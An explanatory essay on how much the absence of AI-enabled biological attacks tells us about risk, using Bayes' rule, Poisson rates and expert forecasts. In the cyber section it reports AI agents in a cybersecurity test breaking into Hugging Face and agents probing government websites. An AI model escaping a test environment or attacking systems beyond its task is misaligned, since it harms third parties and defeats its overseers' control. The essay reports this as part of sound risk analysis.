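# How much quiet years after a dangerous AI capability appears tell us about the danger

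## The argument from silence and the rule for weighing it

To argue from silence is to conclude that something is untrue because an expected sign of it has not appeared. In debates about artificial intelligence, the argument goes roughly like this. Experts named a capability as dangerous, most often the ability to help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Developers then released models that had, or might have had, the capability, and no catastrophe followed. So the experts set the threshold too low, and the next one can be higher.

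Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reported in February 2026 that no AI-enabled biological attack had happened yet, and gave this as a reason why well-informed people cannot agree how worried to be. In October, Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* reported no public evidence that an AI agent had begun a weapons project on its own or released a pathogen, but added that this absence "should not end the inquiry". AI-led cyberattacks, however, have already happened, including large ones and some for state espionage, as Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, points out in *The Adolescence of Technology*.

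An older form of this reasoning, unrelated to AI, infers that knowledge isn't the barrier to biological attacks because many people have it and few attacks occur. American universities produce nearly 10,000 PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, according to Transformer, yet the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, remain the deadliest biological attack in modern US history. But Steph Batalis of Georgetown University, quoted in the article, says there have been fewer than a couple of dozen such attacks in history, which makes it hard to tell whether knowledge or something else is the barrier.

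### What a halt trigger is

A halt trigger is a condition, set in advance, under which a developer or government promises to stop, or to add stronger safeguards before continuing. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) calls a capability that serves as this condition a "tripwire". The standard promise is that if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or even development until they are. His first example of X is the ability to coach a nonexpert through making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon.

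Triggers of this kind are common outside AI. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) describes one from 2023, when H5N1 bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. His team had decided beforehand to act if they saw sustained spread between people. They compared records from nearby emergency rooms with those of earlier years and found no unexpected rise, so he recommended that the national security adviser hold off on briefing the president.

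For AI, nobody knows yet where the thresholds belong. Karnofsky says that the companies published their early ones with little explanation of how they had chosen them, and he expects people to make educated guesses and refine them over time. Quiet years matter because they are part of the experience people must use to refine those guesses. A threshold that is too low delays whatever good the halted model would have done. But if the people in charge treat every quiet year as proof of a false alarm, they will keep raising the threshold as models improve, and it will never stop anything. The 2026 forum post *Smokey, This is not ’Nam* complains that something like this is already happening, with people arguing about definitions after models with the capabilities have been deployed. One commenter warns that every line people draw and then ignore makes the next line weaker.

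Under Karnofsky's criteria, a tripwire capability is one that would endanger society *by default*, if developers deployed it widely without the protections in question. He also looks for threats with a "nontrivial" chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion. Neither condition implies an attack within the first five years. If developers did add protections, quiet years don't directly test whether the capability would be dangerous without them.

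### Four explanations of the quiet

The argument from silence moves straight from the quiet to one explanation of it. There are at least four.

Perhaps the threshold was too low, and the capability, as developers defined it or declared it met, adds little danger. *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats* (2024), from the Washington think tank ITIF, is an early statement of this view. It says that experts who had warned about large language models, the systems behind chatbots, looked more closely and concluded that these gave attackers no significant new ability. ITIF drew a lesson about premature regulation. Expert opinion later changed. According to *How to solve AI biosecurity*, another forum post, a literature review in December 2024 still found no immediate risk, but by April 2025 OpenAI judged that its models were approaching the level it calls high risk. More recently, *Anthropic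 Park 2*, by Wain-Hobson, quotes Marc Eloit, a virologist retired from the Institut Pasteur, on the misuse cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026. In his view, a person could have managed all of them without AI. He supports this explanation only in part, because he also thinks that wider access to such protocols raises the risk.

Another explanation is that the capability is dangerous but safeguards have held the rate of attacks down. People attribute this view to others more readily than they defend it themselves. Panjabi lists it as one of two conclusions that most readers draw from a disclosure of misuse, and he accepts neither. MIT Technology Review Japan's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) comes closest to identifying people who hold it when it says that quite a few scientists consider present measures sufficient. Amodei calls Anthropic's classifiers, programs that detect and block weapons-related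 output, highly robust even against sophisticated attack. But he does not say they explain the quiet years, and he notes that some AI companies have no such classifiers. This weakens the explanation, because an attacker can choose the least protected model that is capable enough.

A third possibility is latent danger, where the rate is low now because some other condition is missing and would rise if that condition were met. For Panjabi, the missing condition is the means to do the laboratory work. A model can write a research protocol, but someone still needs synthetic DNA, equipment and a place to grow a virus, and Panjabi writes that AI "has not yet dissolved those barriers". Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, reasons similarly in urging layered defences before AI-enabled weapons become "demonstrably effective". The missing condition could also be motive. Amodei grants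 that people who want to kill at random may lack the patience for months of careful work, but he calls this very flimsy protection because motives can change for no reason at all.

Finally, the rate of attacks may already have risen, but attacks may be so rare or slow that too little time has passed to expect one. Amodei holds roughly this view. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible, but he sees a serious risk of a major one "added up across millions of people and a few years of time". *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* gives a starker estimate for models whose parameters anyone can download. It puts the expected deaths from releasing such models, once they can significantly help amateurs, at around 100,000 a year. Most of that average comes from a small chance of catastrophe, so most years would look quiet even though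 the danger is enormous.

The explanations can overlap. Safeguards may have stopped some attempts while the difficulty of laboratory work stopped others. The arithmetic is simplest if we treat the explanations as mutually exclusive and ask how much the silence should shift our belief from one to another.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The tool for this is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds. Odds are one probability divided by another: if explanation A has a probability of 75% and explanation B has 25%, the odds are 3 to 1 for A. Write S for the observation, here the silence. Then

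P(A | S) / P(B | S) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(S | A) / P(S | B)]

where P(A | S) means the probability of A given that S has happened. The left side is the posterior odds, which are the odds after counting the evidence. The first bracket holds the prior odds, from before. The second holds the likelihood ratio: how probable the silence was if A is true, divided by how probable it was if B is true. In words, posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio. The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability, by which P(A | S) equals P(A) × P(S | A) / P(S). Write the same for B, divide, and P(S) cancels. That cancellation is the practical beauty of the odds form, because nobody has to work out how probable the silence was overall, or list every explanation there could be.

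To fill in the second bracket, one needs the probability of silence under each explanation. Suppose events come at a constant rate of r a year. The expected number in T years is then r times T, as D'Agostini (2020), in *Ratio of counts vs ratio of rates in Poisson processes*, sets out for physicists counting particles. Now cut the T years into n short slices. The chance of an event in any one slice is about rT/n, so the chance of getting through all of them without one is about (1 − rT/n)ⁿ. As the slices get shorter this settles on

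P(no event in T years) = exp(−rT)

where exp is the exponential function, e (about 2.718) raised to the power in the bracket. If the expected number of events is 0.1, the chance of silence is 90%. With one expected event it is 37%, and with three it is 5%. Kipping (2021), in *Black Swans in Astronomical Data*, applies the same formula to strange signals from space that fail to repeat, and draws the natural moral that dry spells much longer than 1/r are improbable.

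The formula assumes, as Kipping states, that the rate stays the same, that one event makes the next neither more nor less likely, and that the observers keep watching in the same way. None of these assumptions is quite true of AI, where models and safeguards change every few months and one attack could inspire another. A constant rate is still the right place to start because the more realistic versions are corrections to it.

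### A dog that has not bitten

A family adopts a dog that comes with a note from the previous owner saying it bites a visitor about twice a year. The shelter suspects that the note belongs to another dog, and says that a dog like this one bites about once in ten years. Before seeing how the dog behaves, the family thinks there is a 75% chance that the note is right, so the prior odds that the dog is gentle are 1 to 3.

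| Time without a bite | Chance of this if the dog is gentle (0.1 a year) | Chance of this if the note is right (2 a year) | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the dog is gentle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 95% | 37% | 2.6 | 46% |
| 1 year | 90% | 14% | 6.7 | 69% |
| 2 years | 82% | 2% | 45 | 94% |

At six months the family should be close to undecided, and after two years they can more or less throw the note away.

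If explanation A puts the rate at r_A and explanation B puts it at r_B, dividing one exponential by the other gives a likelihood ratio for silence of exp((r_B − r_A) × T). This is greater than 1 whenever A has the lower rate, so silence *always* favours the explanation with the lower rate, however short the wait. The size of the shift depends only on the difference between the two expected counts. If two people put the rate at 1 and at 10 events a year, one quiet year gives a ratio of about 8,100 in favour of the lower figure. If they put it at 0.001 and 0.01, their estimates still differ tenfold, but a quiet year gives a ratio of only 1.009.

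Now suppose the family muzzled the dog before every visit, and the muzzle prevents nineteen bites in twenty. A muzzled biter bites 0.1 times a year, and a muzzled gentle dog bites 0.005 times a year. Two years without a bite now give a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2, compared with 45 without the muzzle. The family should still think it about 71% likely that the note was right, only slightly down from 75%, so those two years would be a very poor reason to take the muzzle off.

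### When absence of evidence counts

If an event is more probable under one hypothesis than another, its absence is less probable under that hypothesis, because the probabilities of the event and its absence add up to one under each. So the slogan often used against arguments from silence, that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, is false as a general rule. Anyone who would take an attack as evidence of danger must take the lack of one as some evidence against it.

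The degree can be tiny, which is what the slogan gets right. Fossils are the standard illustration in the philosophy of science. A fossil midway in form between two living species would be good evidence that they share an ancestor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of finding one is 1 in 100 if they do and 1 in 10,000 if they do not. Finding the fossil then multiplies the odds of common ancestry by 100, while failing to find it multiplies the odds of separate ancestry by only 1.01. Few creatures fossilise, and palaeontologists find few of the fossils that exist, so finding nothing is the likely result under either hypothesis. Some silences are no evidence at all. For example, a net with a wide mesh catches no small fish whether or not the lake has any.

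Panjabi's decision in 2023 also rested on an absence, and that absence was strong evidence. If the virus had been spreading from person to person, nearby emergency rooms would probably have seen more patients than usual. His team checked the records and found no such rise, as they would expect if the virus wasn't spreading that way.

The absence of AI-assisted biological attacks is much more like the missing fossil. People expect few attacks whether they think the threshold was too low, credit the safeguards, or think a missing condition is holding the danger back, so the silence leaves the odds among these views about where they were. The argument from silence is correct that quiet years count against a high present rate of attacks, but it is wrong to count them as support only for "threshold too low". The view that too little time has passed does lose ground with each quiet year, but how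 much depends on how many attacks its holders expected by now. Anthropic has placed AI and biorisk "firmly in the category of low-probability/high-impact scenarios", and anyone who started from that view has little reason to change it after a year or two of quiet.

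## Defining the event and starting the clock

Before people can say how many attacks they expected by now, they have to agree on what counts as an attack and when to start counting. Neither is obvious, and whether the past few years count as quiet depends on both.

### What counts as an event

Suppose a man with a chemistry degree asks a chatbot about ricin, a poison found in castor beans, and mails some to a judge. A clerk opens the envelope, but nobody falls ill. A year later, the police find the conversation on his phone. Does this attempt end the quiet period?

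That depends partly on the kind of harm. Ricin comes from a living thing, so many lists would include the letter as a biological attack, but ricin can't start an epidemic, which is what most people who write about AI and biology fear. It also depends on how bad the harm has to be. Olvera, in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, counts only one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001. She also lists a Salmonella attack meant to influence a local election, a release of crop-eating flies in California and two attempts with ricin letters, none of which killed anyone. So there have been at least five attacks if every attempt counts, one if somebody has to die, and none if the minimum is 100,000 deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute uses that last cut-off in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*,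 a survey of experts on the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic.

Setting a high minimum level of harm limits the count to the events people fear, but a few years without one provide little evidence, since almost everyone expects no such event in any given year. A low minimum produces evidence sooner, but a few small attacks, or a lack of them, reveal little about the risk of large ones, because someone who can mail ricin may be far from able to start an epidemic.

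The definition also has to specify how much AI involvement counts. The man used a chatbot, but perhaps he would have found the same information in a library. The relevant test is whether the attack would have happened without AI, but police have no way to establish that. A looser test, that the attacker used AI at all, will soon include most crimes because most people use AI. A very strict test excludes nearly everything. Homeland Security Newswire reported in October that no AI agent was known to have started a weapons project independently. That statement would still have been true if dozens of people had used chatbots to plan attacks.

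The definition of the event doesn't need to mention AI as long as no attack has happened. Suppose attacks without AI happen at a baseline rate of b a year, and the capability adds another a attacks a year if it is dangerous and none if it isn't. The likelihood ratio for a period without attacks depends only on the difference between the total rates in the two cases, so b cancels out, and T quiet years give a ratio of exp(aT) in favour of "not dangerous". Counting only AI-assisted attacks would give the same ratio, even if we never misclassified one. The definition starts to matter when an attack happens. If a and b are both 0.05, an attack of unknown origin only doubles the odds that the capability is dangerous, while an attack that clearly depended on AI would make it almost certain.

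Finally, someone has to confirm the event. The developer has the chat logs but has a commercial interest in what they show. Police and health agencies are more independent but may never see the logs. Even with the logs, motives are hard to read. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic described intent as difficult to determine when it disclosed five cases of possible weapons-related misuse in September. If nobody has settled these rules in advance, people who want the threshold raised will say the ricin letter doesn't count because nobody died, and people who want to keep it where it is will say the letter does count.

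### When the biological clock started

A quiet period also needs a start date, and there are several candidates.

The earliest date is April 2025. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the non-profit SecureBio, consists of questions about how to fix virology experiments that have gone wrong. SecureBio and the Forecasting Research Institute found that OpenAI's o3 model could match a top-performing team of virologists on it, which most experts surveyed had not expected until after 2030. The questions are hard enough that three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on portions of the test, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. But a good score doesn't mean a model has met the threshold. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) treats it as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, which is less than the ability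 to carry out misuse from start to finish. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, looked for tests of biological risk at eight developers. Four had released no information about any, and the tests the other four described barely covered hands-on skill or access to a well-equipped laboratory.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025) explains why the company applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4. Its policy required them for any model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic applied them without having determined that Opus 4 could do this. It couldn't rule out the possibility, because the model had done clearly better than its predecessor on key tests and some outside testers reported that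 it performed differently in kind from anything they had tried before. The company added that it might remove the protections if the model turned out not to have this capability.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July. Its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) treated ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and run code for its user, as "High" in biology and chemistry. This was the company's first such designation in biology, according to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*. A model meets the High threshold if it could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm, and OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent could. It used almost the same sentence for GPT-5. Both companies' designations were precautionary, meaning that they treated a threshold as met because they couldn't show that the model was below it.

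Anthropic's wording has since become firmer. In June 2026 it wrote that it would "treat" Claude Mythos 5 as having "CB-1" capabilities, its new name for the ability to help with known chemical and biological weapons, and in July it used the same verb for Claude Opus 5. By September, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that it "judges" the model to have these capabilities, which it took to mean that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to synthesise a known weapon.

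| Possible start | What happened | What was known then | Months to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3 matches a top team on the virology test | The model is good at troubleshooting experiments | 18 |
| May 2025 | Anthropic activates ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic can't rule out that the model needs it | 17 |
| July 2025 | OpenAI treats ChatGPT agent as High | OpenAI has no definitive evidence of the capability | 15 |
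| September 2026 | Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities | Anthropic believes the capability is there, with some uncertainty | 1 |

The count stops in October 2026 because the public statements end then. Transformer reported in February that no AI-enabled biological attack had happened. In September, Anthropic wrote that its five cases were not evidence of imminent biological threats that Claude had made worse. The October statement from Homeland Security Newswire covers only agents acting independently.

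The start date matters a good deal. Suppose the capability adds an average of one attack every two years. Seventeen quiet months then give a likelihood ratio of exp(0.5 × 17/12), or about 2.0, against the danger, while one quiet month gives 1.04. Now suppose the capability is equally likely to have arrived in May 2025 or September 2026. The correct way to combine the two dates is to average the chance of silence, which is 49% with the early date and 96% with the late one. The average is 73%, which gives a ratio of about 1.4. Counting from May 2025 as if Anthropic had confirmed the capability then therefore overstates the evidence against the danger.

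The first randomised trial to test novices in a real laboratory is evidence for a later date. Hindustan Times reports that the trial, published in February 2026, found that AI models gave beginners no significant help with tasks relevant to producing a virus. But OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound, because better prompting or further training might bring out abilities that the tests missed. A model could therefore have had the capability before anyone designated it. In June 2025, Ho and Berg saw no strong evidence that models enabled amateurs to make bioweapons, yet thought Anthropic's precaution was largely justified. These views are consistent, because a precaution can be sensible even if the danger turns out to be absent.

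The definitions have also changed during the period being counted. Anthropic's (2026) policy version log shows that the company revised CB-2, its higher threshold, which covers novel chemical and biological weapons, in May 2026. We also rely mostly on developers' own word for when a capability appeared. *Review of the CB risk determination* agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2, but objects that the company disclosed no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks, and that its human evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts.

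### The cyber record

In cybersecurity, the designations came later, and incidents have been reported. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cyber in February 2026, with GPT-5.3-Codex, again as a precaution. In September it named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at "Critical", the next level up. But Anthropic had already reported in November 2025 that state-backed hackers had used Claude in an espionage campaign. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. METR, which evaluates AI systems, later found that about 700 agents had taken part.

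Someone who starts the cyber clock at OpenAI's first High designation would miss the espionage campaign. That campaign involved another company's model, but a designation can still come too early in one field and too late in another.

| Event counted | Biology | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Possible misuse that a developer has disclosed | Anthropic's five cases | The espionage campaign |
| Completed attack with AI involvement, however small | None reported | The espionage campaign and the Hugging Face break-in |
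| Attack by AI agents that no person asked for | None reported | The Hugging Face break-in |
| $10 billion in damage or 100,000 deaths | None reported | None reported |

Biology and cyber have both been quiet if we count only catastrophes, but neither has been quiet if we count disclosed misuse. The familiar contrast, in which biology is quiet and cyber is not, appears only if we count completed attacks of modest size.

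Modest events can still change risk assessments. Anthropic has raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, from very low to low. It attributes the change to recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

### Years, people or attempts

Statisticians call the amount of opportunity for an event its exposure, and the expected number of events is the rate multiplied by the exposure. Calendar time is the simplest measure of exposure, but it can include periods when the event could not have happened. For example, a year without crashes is weaker evidence that a road is safe if the road was closed for ten months.

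Some of the quiet in biology is due to restricted access. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Only vetted people and organisations get direct access to Mythos 5.1, while everyone else gets a version with more safeguards. The months since these launches provide some evidence about how well the restrictions work, but little about what would happen if anyone could use the capability freely.

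How much the quiet tells us also depends on how many people could carry out an attack. Olvera asked two experts how many Americans have the resources to misuse viral genomes. Matt Sharkey of the think tank RAND estimated 6,000 to 10,000 in universities alone. Michael Montague, who thinks nearly everyone would fail at the hardest laboratory step, estimated 40 to 70. If, for illustration, one such person in 10,000 made an attack in any given year, 10,000 people would be expected to make 1.4 attacks in seventeen months, and the chance of no attacks would be 24%. With 50 people, that chance would be more than 99%. Seventeen months without an attack are therefore fairly good evidence against that attack rate if Sharkey is right, but practically no evidence if Montague is.

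People fear that AI will make this group much larger. If the number of people with access to a dangerous capability doubles every six months, more than half the exposure of the past eighteen months falls in the last six. Attackers who started in those six months may be quiet only because they are still preparing.

For cyber, attempts are usually the best unit. They take little effort, attackers repeat them, and defenders can log many of them, so a failure rate per attempt is informative. For the Hugging Face break-in, the exposure was the number of test runs in which agents had a chance to get out, since no user took part. Biological attempts are too few and too secret to count this way. The best measure would be the number of capable people with unrestricted access, multiplied by the years they have had it. In practice people use calendar years, and they should at least discount the months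 when safeguards blocked that access.

### Attacks that nobody has counted

Some attacks may never be reported. If investigators detect and correctly trace only a fraction d of attacks, the reported rate is d times the true rate, and the exponent in the likelihood ratio shrinks by the same factor. At a rate of one extra attack every two years, the ratio after seventeen months without a reported attack falls from 2.0 to 1.4 if half of all attacks go undetected or are traced incorrectly.

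How many attacks would escape notice depends on their size. The Salmonella attack on Olvera's list took place in Oregon in 1984, when members of a religious commune contaminated restaurant salad bars. Health officials at first blamed food handlers, and it took about a year to establish that the contamination was deliberate. An attack that killed 100,000 people would attract far more attention, but its cause might still be hard to establish. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about "human-caused" epidemics. If that phrase includes laboratory accidents, the world may already have had one this decade, depending on where COVID-19 came from, which is still disputed.

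The public may not hear about an incident until long after someone knows what happened. Bettelheim and Owens report that the five cases Anthropic disclosed on 10 September 2026 had come to light between December and August, so the company may have known of the oldest for about nine months. The Associated Press reported in late September that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites during the summer. Hugging Face announced its break-in four days before OpenAI discovered that its own agents were probably responsible.

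A cautious person would therefore stop the count some months before the present. Allowing nine months for delays in reporting leaves eight of the seventeen quiet months since May 2025. Nine months is too long for a mass killing, which would be news the same week even if nobody yet knew the cause, but it's about right for events that only a developer can see in its logs.

### The anthropic shadow

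Some disasters would leave nobody to count them. If an eruption had wiped out all life on Earth, there would be no geologists to find its traces. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) called histories that end this way the "anthropic shadow", in their paper of that name. They argued that people who estimate risks from the historical record will systematically underestimate the risk of any catastrophe that destroys its observers. For events that would certainly end humanity, they thought we should have "no confidence" in such estimates. If the same were true of AI, we could learn nothing about the danger from quiet years.

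The argument resembles a warning about survivorship bias, the mistake of treating survivors as typical. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) imagines a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and observes that none has had a fatal heart attack. This is little evidence about the diet, since he would have found living centenarians however unhealthy it was. But if he had chosen ten young people at random and all of them had reached 100, that would be good evidence for the diet. Neither group includes a fatal heart attack, but survival is informative only in the second, because he didn't select people for having survived.

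Thomas thinks that ours does, and he uses an imaginary supervolcano to show why. It erupts before each generation with probability P, and life survives each eruption with probability Q. Suppose Q is one half and the hundredth generation looks back on ten eruptions. That record suggests that P is about 10%, but survivors never see the fatal eruptions. Among worlds that last a hundred generations, ten eruptions is the expected number if P is 2/11, or about 18%. Taken alone, the count favours 18% over 10% by a factor of about 6. However, the chance of lasting a hundred generations is 0.59% if P is 10% and 0.0073% if P is 2/11, so survival favours 10% by a factor of about 80. Together, the evidence favours 10% by about 13 to 1.

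This is because the chance of k eruptions in n generations, all of them survivable, is proportional to Pᵏ(1 − P)ⁿ⁻ᵏQᵏ. Qᵏ doesn't depend on P, so it cancels when one compares two values of P, leaving the formula for estimating the bias of a coin. Thomas adds that a Martian who watched the Earth, and whose own existence never depended on the volcano, should reach the same estimate as the survivors.

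A commenter on the forum post *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* defends a weaker version of the argument. The commenter grants that the anthropic shadow matters little for asteroids and supervolcanoes, since there seem to have been few near misses, but argues that past escapes are still poor evidence about new kinds of apocalypse. That conclusion is reasonable even without the shadow. Asteroids and engineered viruses have different causes, so a good record with one is weak evidence about the other.

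The anthropic shadow applies only to events that would leave no observers. An epidemic that killed 100,000 people, or even 100 million, would leave billions to record it, so its absence is ordinary evidence. The dispute is relevant to human extinction, but it makes little difference who is right over a period this short. On Thomas's view, seventeen quiet months would give a likelihood ratio of 1.014 against a 1% yearly risk of extinction. If the quiet were no evidence at all, the ratio would be exactly 1.

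Ordinary survivorship bias is a bigger problem. People who want to show that warnings about AI are false alarms will naturally choose biology as their example, because it has stayed quiet, and leave out cyber. To avoid this, they would have to list every capability proposed as a trigger before looking at what happened, then count the events for each.

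## Giving each explanation a rate and computing the likelihood ratios

To compare the four explanations, we need a rate for each. We can't look these rates up, because no terrorist is known to have caused a large epidemic. Developers' tests don't supply them either, because they measure what a model can do, and how often somebody uses it to do harm also depends on many other things. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) concludes that mapping capability directly to risk isn't feasible. Its solution is expert elicitation, which means questioning experts in a structured way, as the nuclear power industry also does.

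Two 2025 studies produced rates for biology that we can use. One surveyed a large panel for the final probability, and the other split the probability into parts and estimated each part.

### A panel's estimates

For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, most of them with doctorates, and 22 superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of predicting geopolitical events. Participants estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then estimated it again under 13 scenarios in which AI models had reached a stated capability by early 2026.

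The median expert put the baseline at 0.3% a year, or about one such epidemic every 330 years. If AI matched the top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the median rose to 1.5%, or one every 67 years. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

Participants also considered safeguards in a different scenario, where AI had enabled half of non-experts to make a living influenza virus. The median expert put the risk in that scenario at 1.25%. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions) and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

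It's odd that 1.25% is less than 1.5%. A world in which half of non-experts can make influenza should be more dangerous than one in which a model does well on a test about laboratory problems, since such a model might still be of little use to a beginner. The difference may just be noise, because both figures are medians of a few dozen rough guesses. This is a good reason not to take small differences between such numbers seriously.

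The study covers epidemics of any human origin, including laboratory accidents and attacks by governments, so the 0.3% isn't an estimate of terrorism alone.

### A rate built from its parts

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) complained in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* that research in this field mostly tested whether chatbots give people useful information. None of the studies they found had connected better information to the later steps of an attack, such as the laboratory work. They called for analysis of the whole chain of steps.

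In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the non-profit GovAI, Righetti (2025) tries to estimate the rate of one narrow kind of event, in which an individual or very small group engineers and releases a virus and at least 10,000 people die. He multiplies five parameters to get the rate: the number of people in a group, the share who could make a virus, the share of those who would not be stopped, the chance that a capable person tries in a given year, and the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic. His model's sixth parameter is the number of deaths if there is an epidemic, which doesn't affect how likely a quiet year is.

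Righetti estimates the rate twice, once without AI help and once with it. The estimate with AI assumes that models have passed two tests. In the first, a randomised trial finds that AI raises by ten percentage points the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus. In the second, AI helps such graduates write attack plans that a panel of national security judges rates as satisfactory. The table shows his central figures for both cases, and the last column gives the product of the other figures in each row.

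| Group | People | Could make a virus | Would not be stopped | Would try, per million capable people a year | Expected attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biologists with PhDs | 150,000 | 20%, with AI 40% | 67% | 0.3, with AI 0.3 | 0.0060, with AI 0.0121 |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1%, with AI 11% | 26% | 0.03, with AI 0.06 | 0.0016, with AI 0.0343 |
| Other people | 200 million | 0.1%, with AI 1% | 26% | 0.01, with AI 0.02 | 0.0005, with AI 0.0104 |
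| Total | | | | | 0.0081, with AI 0.0568 |

(Righetti's tables label the fourth column as the share who *would* be stopped, but his text treats it as a success rate, and his results come out right only on that reading.)

Righetti thinks that roughly one attack in five would become an epidemic. Taking a fifth of each total gives 0.16% a year without AI and 1.14% with it. His own figures are 0.15% and 1.05% (he sometimes rounds the second to 1.0%). They differ slightly because he ran simulations that drew each parameter from a range of values.

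In those simulations, the number of people able to carry out an attack rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, while the risk rises only sevenfold. The risk rises less because most of the newly capable people belong to groups he thinks are less inclined to attack. Biologists with PhDs account for about three quarters of expected attacks without AI, but only a fifth with it.

The least certain part of the model is the chance that someone tries. Righetti doubles it for everyone except the PhDs, reasoning that people will be more willing to try if they know AI can help them. This is plausible, but he has no direct evidence for it. Without the doubling, the risk in the table falls from 1.14% to about 0.7%, so nearly half of the added risk depends on a guess about motive.

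Righetti's 90% intervals are wide, running from 0.02% to 1.4% for the baseline and from 0.15% to 12.75% with AI. They overlap a good deal, and the top of the baseline interval is higher than his central estimate with AI. He also had six experts and five superforecasters review the model and give their own estimates. Their medians were lower than his, at 0.1% for the baseline and 0.6% with AI. The web page for GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives this lower pair as Righetti's own conclusion.

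### How much weight the numbers can bear

The studies' central estimates are closer than one might expect, ranging from 0.1% to 0.3% for the baseline and from 0.6% to 1.5% for the elevated rate. But they aren't really independent. Righetti's reviewers read a draft of his reasoning before answering, which may have pulled their estimates towards his. The Forecasting Research Institute had also recommended his five superforecasters because they gave good answers in its own survey.

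Agreement between medians also hides how much individuals disagree. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report a later survey of 77 people by the Institute. The median estimate of the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%, this time counting outbreaks that cause either 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. But a quarter of the participants said 0.005% or less and another quarter said 1% or more, so the middle half of the estimates spanned a 200-fold range.

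The later survey also casts some doubt on the 1.5%. OpenAI's o3 had already met the condition that the earlier experts attached to this figure, so if forecasters had taken it literally, the later survey should have produced something close to 1.5% rather than 0.3%. Part of the difference may be because the surveys used different definitions and mostly different people. Some forecasters may also have expected safeguards to work. But perhaps the earlier experts expected a model that could beat virologists on a test to be more useful in a laboratory than it turned out to be.

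Researchers could check the forecasters on one question, the results of the randomised trial with novices in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). The median forecast of the 77 participants was that 12% of novices with only the internet and 27% of those who also had AI would complete the three main tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. The virologists, who know the most about the work, made the worst predictions (30% and 40%), and the superforecasters made the best (8% and 16%).

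Parry and colleagues then told the participants the results and asked again about the risk of an outbreak. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and 9 raised them, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. So most people didn't think they had been badly wrong about epidemics, even though most had been wrong about novices. They still thought novices' ability mattered. Their median estimate was 0.7% if a future trial found that a quarter of the AI group succeeded and only 5% of the internet group did, and 1.3% if half of participants succeeded.

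Other panels, asked slightly different questions, give very different estimates. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated the chance that AI would cause catastrophic harm within five years, which could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. For weapons and cyberattacks, they put the chance above 10% even if governments and companies took pragmatic measures. Spread evenly over the five years, that is more than 2% a year, so a reader who started from this study would use a rate several times higher than the Institute's baseline. Much of the difference may come from cyberattacks, which could do $100 billion of damage without killing anyone.

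Using AI models as forecasters doesn't remove the problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that four leading AI models gave a median chance of 6% that AI will cause a catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity by 2050. The models' answers ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, and human experts gave 2% on a similar question. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) says that checking such estimates against actual outcomes is a "key unresolved challenge".

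These numbers therefore show roughly how rare the event is, but they are too imprecise to distinguish a rate of 0.3% from one of 0.4%. They are worth using if we check whether the conclusion still holds when we make them several times larger or smaller.

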